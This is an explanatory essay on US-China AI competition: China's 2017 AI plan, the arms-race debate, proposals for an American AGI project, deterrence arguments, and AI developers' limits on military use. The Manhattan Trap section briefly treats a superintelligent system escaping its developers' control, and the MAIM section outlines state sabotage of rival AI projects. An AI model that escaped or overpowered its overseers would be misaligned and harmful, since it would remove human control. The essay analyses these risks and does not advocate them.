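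PLA researchers also had stronger evidence than AlphaGo that the American military was interested in AI. In 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had proposed the "Third Offset", a strategy for regaining a military advantage through technologies such as robotics and autonomous systems. PLA researchers followed it closely and feared a "generational gap" between their forces and America's. They were right that the Pentagon wanted AI, but they had no good reason to count DeepMind's work as part of the Pentagon's effort.

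### Measuring the reaction

In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 Columbia University dissertation, Xiao tested whether AlphaGo changed what the Chinese military wrote about. Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event.

As a made-up example, suppose military journals published 20 articles a month on AI before the match and 50 a month afterwards. Part of that rise might have happened anyway, because military research of all kinds was growing. To estimate that part, the researcher looks for a weighted mixture of other subjects, such as 60% radar and 40% satellites, that closely tracked the number of AI articles before March 2016. If the mixture rises from 20 to 30 articles a month after the match, the estimated effect of the match is 20 extra articles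 a month, which is the total rise of 30 minus the 10 expected without it.

Xiao found a significant increase in military AI publications and called AlphaGo's release a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. A close reading of the texts suggested that this was because the researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Xiao's sentence to warn that a rival may believe American AI companies are close to their government even if they are not; the laboratory that developed AlphaGo was not even in the United States.

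The statistical method cannot separate AlphaGo's effect from the effects of other events at about the same time that influenced AI but not the comparison subjects. For example, the Chinese government issued a three-year action plan for AI in May 2016, and the Obama administration published a research strategy for AI that October. The close reading gives some support for AlphaGo's influence, since the military writers repeatedly connected DeepMind with American power. But publications only measure attention, and an officer might write about AI because it had become fashionable, without anyone buying or building anything.

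### What the State Council planned

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the plan's goals in three steps. The dollar figures below use Kania's conversion of 1 trillion yuan to $150 billion.

| Year | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
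| **2020** | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) |
| **2025** | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan ($60 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($750 billion) |
| **2030** | Reach world-leading levels overall and become the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

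To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year between 2020 and 2030. The sums are targets for the size of the industry, not for government spending. The State Council gave no budget for AI. It told officials to make full use of existing funds, attract private investors, and let the market lead in allocating resources. Kania described the plan as "reportedly a multibillion-dollar initiative", which could mean a wide range of sums.

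Most of the plan is about the economy and public services. The State Council wanted AI in factories, farms, banks, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly, as well as in policing and surveillance. It hoped AI would be a new source of growth as the population aged and older industries slowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects the plan to China's wider economic strategy, including Made in China 2025, an industrial policy for advanced manufacturing.

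Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, note that Chinese technology giants invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017) describes a boom that already included chatbot start-ups and Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China accounted for 48% of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017.

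One of the plan's six main tasks is to strengthen "military-civilian integration", which American writers usually call military-civil fusion. Kania defines this as a strategy for sharing resources and building lasting links among the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities, so that technology can serve both the armed forces and economic growth. The task takes up only about 160 words in DigiChina's translation. The State Council called for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", which seems to mean planning and war games. It also wanted all kinds of AI to become "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation", and military AI to flow back into civilian use.

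The plan also mentions national defence in its guiding principles and where it requires soldiers and civilians to share research platforms, so a reader who skipped the 160 words would still learn of its military purpose.

### How Americans used the plan

Some Americans took the plan as a sign that China meant to compete and that a new period of technological rivalry had begun, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). Parts of the plan supported this reading. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of building a "first-mover advantage". It justified this by pointing out that the major developed countries already had their own AI strategies.

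Kania, who had helped to translate the plan, opened *Battlefield Singularity* in November 2017 with the sentence about international competition. She concluded that the US military had to recognise the PLA as a "true peer competitor", and recommended adequate research funding and action against "illicit and problematic technology transfers". She also warned that this competition could produce "destabilizing arms race dynamics" and urged Washington to seek ways to reduce the risk. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute later republished the translation in *In Their Own Words*.

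Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that China would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the State Council's target of 2030. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission said it took seriously China's ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It urged Washington to raise non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026.

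The plan also became part of the case for US technology controls. Kania reported that Chinese investors had made 641 technology deals in the United States between 2012 and mid-2017, worth $19 billion. Congress was already debating whether to review such deals more strictly, and she expected more friction because the plan encouraged Chinese AI companies to buy foreign ones. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export controls, explained that China "seeks to become a world leader in artificial intelligence by 2030", a goal set in the State Council's plan, and that it was using its supercomputers to modernise its armed forces.

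None of this proves that the plan caused the American measures. In April 2017, three months before the plan appeared, the Pentagon had set up Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and objects in drone video. Robert Work, who first led the project, was already worried about Chinese military AI. In a separate paper of the dissertation, Xiao offers another explanation for the chip controls, arguing that states often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to run out. On this account, Washington acted because China was getting closer to making its own chips. The 2017 plan would still have mattered, since in it the State Council named high-end chips as a weakness it wanted to fix, but the plan's military paragraph would have mattered less.

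By 2025 American politicians could invoke an AI race with China without citing any Chinese document. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Vice-President Vance worried that a pause for safety might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Lawfare, which quotes both men, notes that members of Congress and companies often invoke a race with China to argue for light regulation of AI.

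### How far the inference was warranted

Americans concluded that China wanted to lead the world in AI and that the PLA would use civilian technology, and the State Council had stated both in writing. Later evidence supports the second conclusion. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA and found that most were private technology companies founded after 2010, many of which had received some form of state help. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024 and counted 1,560 different winners, so the work did not go only to a handful of state arms makers.

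The belief that any Chinese AI company is an arm of the Chinese military needs more evidence. Selling software to the PLA shows that a company will work for the military, as American companies work for the Pentagon, but it does not show whether the company could have refused. Kania thought that Chinese companies, universities and armed forces worked together more closely than American ones, and she expected this to give the PLA an advantage. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two countries differently, but she described the advantage only as a possibility.

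The weakest inference, and a badly wrong one, would have been to read the $150 billion target for 2030 as a government budget. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET report, estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly a hundredth of that target. The estimate may be too low, since armies hide some of their purchases, but it is still the closest of these figures to what a foreign defence planner needs to know. The State Council published nothing comparable.

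The State Council set ambitious goals but admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and algorithms and had far too few leading researchers. According to Kania, LinkedIn data from early 2017 showed 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, but these figures exclude people who do not use LinkedIn.

Part of the problem was that the State Council was writing for several audiences. Local officials and investors needed to know that AI was a national priority, and grand targets made that clear, but foreign defence ministries read the same targets. Leaving out the military paragraph would not have reassured those ministries for long, because military-civil fusion was already national policy and the omission would have looked like concealment. They would have learned more from a breakdown of civilian and military spending, if outsiders could check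 it.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to *Battlefield Singularity*, opens *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) with "There is no AI arms race." Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that build up weapons or military budgets unusually fast in response to each other. Military spending on AI has been too small to fit that description. In October 2025 Scharre put AI at barely 1% of the American defence budget, so doubling it would add only about 1% to the total. He thought the real competition between the United States and China was over whose armed forces could learn to use AI well.

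Academic publications do not look like a race either. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* found that each country's output of AI papers had grown exponentially at a remarkably stable rate over the long term. If each country had been reacting to the other's breakthroughs, one would expect sudden jumps. Xiao did find a jump, but in Chinese military publications, which are a small part of AI research. The two findings are compatible if AlphaGo alarmed Chinese officers but did not much change the work of civilian scientists.

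Economists object to the term for a different reason. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) classes AI with electricity and telecommunications as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can raise output in many industries. An arms race is roughly zero-sum, since one side's gain in security is the other's loss. But if Chinese hospitals diagnose illnesses better, American patients lose nothing. Leading AI companies do compete for market share, which is close to zero-sum, and the essay suggests that people mistakenly project this competition onto countries. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons.

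Countries that use a general-purpose technology widely also gain more from it than the country that invents it. Factories took decades to become measurably more productive after electricity arrived. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions changed the balance of power mainly through this slow spread, or diffusion, across whole economies. If he is right, a country gains little by getting a new model a few months before others, and much more by training enough engineers to put such models to work. Rushing would then be a poor strategy even for a government that cared only about power.

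These arguments are stronger against the idea of a sprint with a finishing line than against the fear that one country will end up with a much stronger army. A richer economy can pay for such an army, and many civilian advances have military uses. Scharre's figure of 1% also leaves out the largest cost, developing commercial models, which private investors pay for. A defence ministry can then buy access to the models for comparatively little. In 2025 the big American technology companies spent hundreds of times more on infrastructure than the maximum value of the Pentagon's awards to four leading developers. A foreign planner who looked only at the defence budget would miss most of the capability available to the Pentagon.

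People who believe they are in a race may act as though they are, even if the term is wrong. Scharre makes this point himself, and worries that competitors will cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. When Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he said the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Lawfare. Alignment here means that an AI system does what people want. Hegseth openly accepted less reliable systems in exchange for speed because he expected military AI to be "a race".

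Chinese officials also saw the danger. In July 2018 Fu Ying, a senior member of China's legislature, called for cooperation to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI", and other diplomats warned of an arms race, according to CNAS (2019). Such statements were easy to make, and military-civil fusion continued. An American official could believe Fu was sincere and still plan on the assumption that the PLA would get whatever Chinese companies built.

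False beliefs of this kind can also become true, because each side's precautions give the other better reason to fear it. The Chinese officers who treated Google's AI as American state power in 2016 had little evidence for that view beyond AlphaGo. By July 2025, Google had a Pentagon AI contract that covered warfighting and intelligence.

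## Proposals for an American national AI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, proposed that the United States race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program", a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. By January 2026 President Trump had promoted a $500 billion data-centre venture and launched a national programme for AI in science, and the Pentagon had ordered its forces to adopt AI much faster. These initiatives differed greatly in their funding and authority.

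### What each initiative committed

All 12 USCC commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to authorise and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before its other work, so the project could have got chips and electrical equipment ahead of other buyers. But the commission named no sum, and it can't spend public money or give orders itself.

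Its goal was also unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that met only the first half of this definition might resemble a very capable office worker, but the second half describes something close to superintelligence.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report contained little evidence of a Chinese AGI project. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, gave Axios (2025) a different reason. He thought the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than expected. A Chinese official could use the same argument to justify a Chinese project. A year later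 the commission also called for a national effort in quantum technology, arguing that whoever led in quantum and AI would "control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

Stargate, announced on 21 January 2025, had far more funding, but from private investors. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Just Security reports that Trump said at the White House that the company "will invest $500 billion at least", which made the intention sound like a commitment. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) names the first investors as the Japanese company SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company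 from Abu Dhabi. The partners nevertheless promised a "strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". A foreign government could therefore mistake a commercial venture with foreign shareholders for an American state programme, especially after seeing the president launch it.

Trump invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single platform, and to show within 270 days that the platform could work on at least one scientific problem. The order covered subjects such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials, and did not set AGI as a goal. It provided no new money, since only Congress can do that. However, the Energy Department is responsible for America's nuclear warheads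 as well as much of its civilian science, and some of its laboratories work on both. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the programme is civilian or military, even if most of the work is peaceful.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 was openly military. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered seven leading projects, including drone swarms and AI agents for battle planning and office work. He also wanted military users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Unlike the commission's advice, his orders bound the department, but they mostly concerned the use of models that companies had already built.

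| Initiative | What someone ordered or committed | What remained a proposal or a hope |
|---|---|---|
| **USCC proposal, November 2024** | Nothing beyond advice to Congress | An AGI programme with public funding and first call on supplies |
| **Stargate, January 2025** | Private partners said they would start deploying $100 billion at once | The other $400 billion, and the benefit to national security |
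| **Genesis Mission, November 2025** | The Energy Department had to build a shared platform and demonstrate it within 270 days | New funding, and results on the scale of the Manhattan Project |
| **Pentagon strategy, January 2026** | Seven projects, and a 30-day target for fielding new models | Lasting military superiority through AI |

None of the four created a government project to build superintelligence. The Genesis Mission came closest in name, the Pentagon strategy in military purpose, and Stargate in scale. A careful foreign analyst would treat them as separate, but one who feared the worst could easily see them as a single plan.

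### Chinese reactions

Chinese distrust of the commission is easier to document than any change in Chinese policy in response to its AGI proposal. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), described the USCC as hawkish on China and accused it of hyping a Chinese advantage in data. A few weeks earlier, Kuiken had led the commission's first visit to China in seven years, and complained that he could not get many of the meetings he wanted.

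Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told reporters that Beijing regarded the commission as a participant in policymaking, not a neutral fact-finder. He said Beijing would see risk and little gain in letting executives of leading technology companies speak candidly to the commissioners. If he is right, distrust deprived the commissioners of one way to learn whether Chinese companies were actually racing towards AGI.

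These reactions came almost two years after the AGI proposal and concerned the commission's work as a whole. They do not show that China started or accelerated an AGI programme because of the proposal. Xiao's study of AlphaGo gives a reason to expect that Chinese officers noticed Stargate, since AlphaGo had alarmed them even though no president had promoted it.

### The case for racing

Advocates of a race usually want to prevent a Chinese lead, and many see an American lead as the best protection for democracy. Kuiken told Axios that he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice-chair, worried less about light regulation than about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

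*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the stronger form of this view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI to eventually do most of the work of improving AI. The country with the best systems would then improve them fastest, so even a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. That country could use its lead to develop new weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's nuclear forces, huge drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only a few months could be decisive.

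On this view, a democracy that held back would risk its independence by relying on an authoritarian rival's restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he hoped would keep them from being "undermined, conquered, or sabotaged by autocracies". The lead would therefore deter attacks, and win a war if deterrence failed.

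Some advocates also think racing is the best route to an agreement. Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence. He thought China would accept because it would have no better option. But China would have to rely on a promise from a country that no longer had much to fear from breaking it. Aschenbrenner wanted to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort, so he recognised that a losing side might use force rather than wait for an offer.

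Sarah Kreps makes an argument for speed that does not depend on American dominance. Her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection for RAND and Perry World House, argues that the most dangerous time may be a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI. She argues that fast and open progress would shorten this period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, with worse consequences as their systems improve. Kreps's argument requires both speed and openness, but a government that hopes to win a race has good reason to hide its progress.

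### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the dominance doctrine while accepting its premise of a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, they reason, only if it met two conditions. It would have to improve military power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement or interfere in time. It would also have to let its owner escape nuclear retaliation, because otherwise even a much weaker nuclear power could deter an attack.

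The first danger is that China might start a war by attacking an American project before it was finished, to save its nuclear deterrent, as described earlier. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope for a limited American response. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. War games show what players consider plausible, but the players do not face real consequences.

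The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what superintelligence could do. But then, they argue, China would not be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States could also keep the project secret, but this would be very hard with so many buildings, chips, power lines and researchers involved. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. China might also refrain from attacking if it thought it could still win. That would require a close race, in which neither country could slow down for safety without risking falling behind.

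Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research or the finished model, the United States will not gain a lead from its spending. But security good enough to stop them would give China more reason to use force. Tight security might also concentrate the project in a few places, making those places better targets.

The next danger is that the developers lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it would be both more likely and more harmful if the advocates' own assumptions are right. A system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. A sudden jump in ability would leave little time to test whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still worked on the new one. A race also draws people and computers away from research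 on control.

Advocates often argue that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to be careful. But a lead wide enough to allow caution would also give China a reason to attack the project or steal from it, and a narrow lead would leave no time for caution. Kuiken's preference for American democracy does not resolve this problem, because it concerns who should own a system that people can control.

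If the United States avoided war and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a government department, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. They could more easily carry out a coup, and courts and elections might not be able to stop them. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic America would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they worry that America would not stay democratic if the project were built quickly and in secret, without public debate.

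They conclude that each country would do better if both held back. Holding back would then depend on trust, as in the trust dilemma described earlier.

### Testing the premises

The weakest step in the argument may be the claim that a race makes no sense if China is unaware of what superintelligence could do. An American president could believe that Chinese leaders will understand its potential in three years and hope to build it in two, so the argument for racing can rest on fear of a future rival alone. However, anyone who wanted to exploit that window would be unwise to call publicly for a Manhattan Project.

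The assumption that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence is also open to doubt. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not allow either a reliable first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against it. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect important systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. If even a few warheads got through, the attacker might lose several cities.

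If Fearon is right, the United States has less need to win a race and China has less need to stop it, which makes both the case for racing and the Manhattan Trap much weaker. Fearon is more worried that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger that a lead over China would do little to remove.

Advocates also assume that a lead would last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This is good evidence that companies catch up quickly under present conditions, but weaker evidence about a secret project, or about a future in which AI does most AI research, because the leader's systems would then affect how fast it improved.

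A calculation shows why that matters. Suppose country A's AI is 10% better than country B's on some scale. If each system improves at a speed proportional to its ability, A will stay 10% ahead. Now suppose the speed is proportional to the square of ability, so that a system twice as good improves four times as fast. By the time B's system has doubled in ability, A's lead will be 22%. By the time B's has improved tenfold, A's will be 11 times as good as B's.

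The dominance doctrine depends on something like the second case. Shortages of chips or electricity could prevent that case, as could experiments that take a fixed amount of time no matter how clever the researcher is. Espionage could erase the lead at any point. Nobody has shown which case applies, and the record of companies catching up is not enough by itself to settle the question.

AI could also give a country a military advantage that is far from decisive. It might make an army 20% more effective, for instance, without threatening anyone's nuclear deterrent. Pursuing such a lead could be sensible, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore applies to the USCC proposal only if the commission meant the second half of its definition of AGI. It applies much less to the Genesis Mission,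 and hardly at all to a Pentagon plan to give staff officers chatbots.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote, they compared a country with sole control of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They expected rivals to use sabotage to stop a country from gaining this advantage, and thought the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

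The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival bid for AI dominance would disable the rival's project before it succeeded. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none would expect to gain from making a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to make the escalation steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

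The deterrent effect depends on how likely the sabotage is to work. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and rivals stop it with probability *s*. The bid is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5, which is positive only if *s* is below 95%. A larger prize raises this threshold. If being stopped also brings a loss of 100, for example through a wider war, the value becomes 100(1 − *s*) − 100*s* − 5, and the threshold falls to 47.5%. But the saboteur would probably suffer in that war too, which would make its threat less credible.

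A state considering sabotage also has to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for dominance through AI might look like a company training its next commercial model. If the state waited for proof, it could be too late to stop the bid, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary commercial product. Progress from better algorithms would be especially easy to miss.

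Even a successful attack might only delay the project. The owner could keep copies of a model elsewhere, spread training over several sites, or rebuild, and would probably hide the next project more carefully. A state that fears sabotage has every reason to take such precautions in advance, which would reduce the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. Governments are also under pressure to protect their AI projects. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for AI security. The top-ranked item was a national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets.

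Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are hard to deter by threatening retaliation because the victim may not know who carried them out. A state might also blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack.

MAIM is more persuasive as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for stability. It shares the first step of the Manhattan Trap argument, which is that a visible bid for dominance will invite attack. The two differ on whether governments could rely on the threat of attack to keep each other in check.

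### How likely is a preventive attack?

A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Zachary Burdette and colleagues (2025), at RAND, consider a preventive war over AI less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. It would require a rare combination of conditions: leaders would have to expect a very large shift in power, believe that an attack would delay it for long enough, accept the likely consequences, and see no better way to protect themselves.

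Suppose a government has an even chance of holding each of the four beliefs, and the beliefs are independent. The chance that it holds all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each belief is 80% likely, the chance rises to 41%. The true figure could be higher because the beliefs are not independent. A leader who is terrified of superintelligence, for example, will probably also make greater sacrifices to stop it. The example mainly shows how quickly the danger could grow if leaders became more convinced on several points at once.

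There are currently good reasons to doubt each of them. Governments disagree about what advanced AI will be able to do and when. The computers are in many places, and a country could replace them. An attack on the American mainland or on China could lead to nuclear war. A government that falls behind can also spend more on its own research, steal its rival's, or strengthen its nuclear forces. Comparable fears in the past did not always lead to war. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference.

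Cyberattacks and other covert sabotage are more likely than open war because they cost less and the attackers can deny responsibility. Even if war is unlikely, there could therefore be a good deal of sabotage, some of which could escalate.

The estimate could also change quickly, because it depends on what leaders believe. Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming first strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. He suggests that a country could avert such an attack by protecting its AI facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering its rival benefits, such as more openness or shared technology, that make waiting more attractive than attacking. Protection and threats may alarm a rival that already suspects a bid for dominance. A president who compares his science programme to the building of the atomic bomb may also alarm that rival, even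 if Congress has given the programme no new money.

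## Limits that developers set on military use

A developer that wants to look less threatening can promise to bar certain military uses of its technology. Companies usually aim such promises at their own staff, who may refuse to build weapons, and at customers who would rather not buy from an arms supplier, but foreign defence ministries can read them too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all set such limits. Google and OpenAI later loosened theirs. Anthropic kept two of its limits, and the Pentagon began removing Anthropic's models.

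### Google and Project Maven

Google worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video. The company said its software only flagged images for people to review. But in the spring of 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter telling management that Google "should not be in the business of war", and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications that the company would not pursue.

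The list included surveillance that violated international norms, as well as weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Pichai wrote in the same post that Google would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Even Maven might have been allowed under the rule on weapons, because the main purpose of software that labels objects in a video is arguably not to injure anyone. A foreign government could infer that Google would not build missiles, but it could not rule out the use of Google's AI in a war.

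The pledge constrained Google because breaking it would anger employees, customers and the press. It may also have cost the company business. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Because Google gave both reasons, outsiders could not tell how much business the principles had cost it.

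No court or foreign government could enforce the pledge. Google's employees had forced the company to withdraw from Project Maven, but their power over management seems to have weakened since then. In April 2024, Google fired dozens of workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead AI development. They promised human oversight and respect for international law, but no longer ruled out weapons. Google received a Pentagon AI contract five months later.

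Penalties for breaking a promise mean little if a company can cancel the promise first. Foreign defence planners have to think years ahead, so it matters to them how long a pledge will last. If a company has a 10% chance each year of withdrawing its pledge, the chance that the pledge lasts ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and even before Google withdrew it, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir.

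### OpenAI's narrower ban

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, which its customers must accept, prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. On 10 January the company rewrote the policies and removed the words "military and warfare", but it still barred customers from using its models to develop or use weapons. OpenAI described the new version as clearer and did not draw attention to the omission. After the news site The Intercept noticed it, the company said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cyber defence project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

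The original ban was a weak signal. It may have lost OpenAI some military customers, but only OpenAI could enforce it, and the company could rewrite it at any time. The ban was at least simple, since any army that used the models for military work was breaking the rules. Under the new policy, an outsider would have to know what the army was using the models for to tell whether it was breaking them. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced a partnership with the arms company Anduril to improve defences against hostile drones. OpenAI could fairly call this defensive, but a system that helps to shoot down drones is hard to separate from a weapon.

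People at OpenAI knew that foreign governments would struggle with such distinctions. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2024), which two OpenAI staff members helped write, lists military jobs that a general language model could take on, including selecting targets and even a role in nuclear command and control. It warns that states can lie about their plans more easily when a technology gives so little evidence of those plans.

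On 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a new deal with the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked memo that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. On 1 May, OpenAI and Google were among eight companies that agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

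### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic has prohibited some military uses of its model Claude but never promised to avoid military work altogether. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

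In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department's other suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

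Amodei publicly refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He gave a different reason for each exception. He wrote that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anybody's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered today's AI too unreliable to control them. He accepted that they might one day be vital for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to help with research to make them more reliable. He also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

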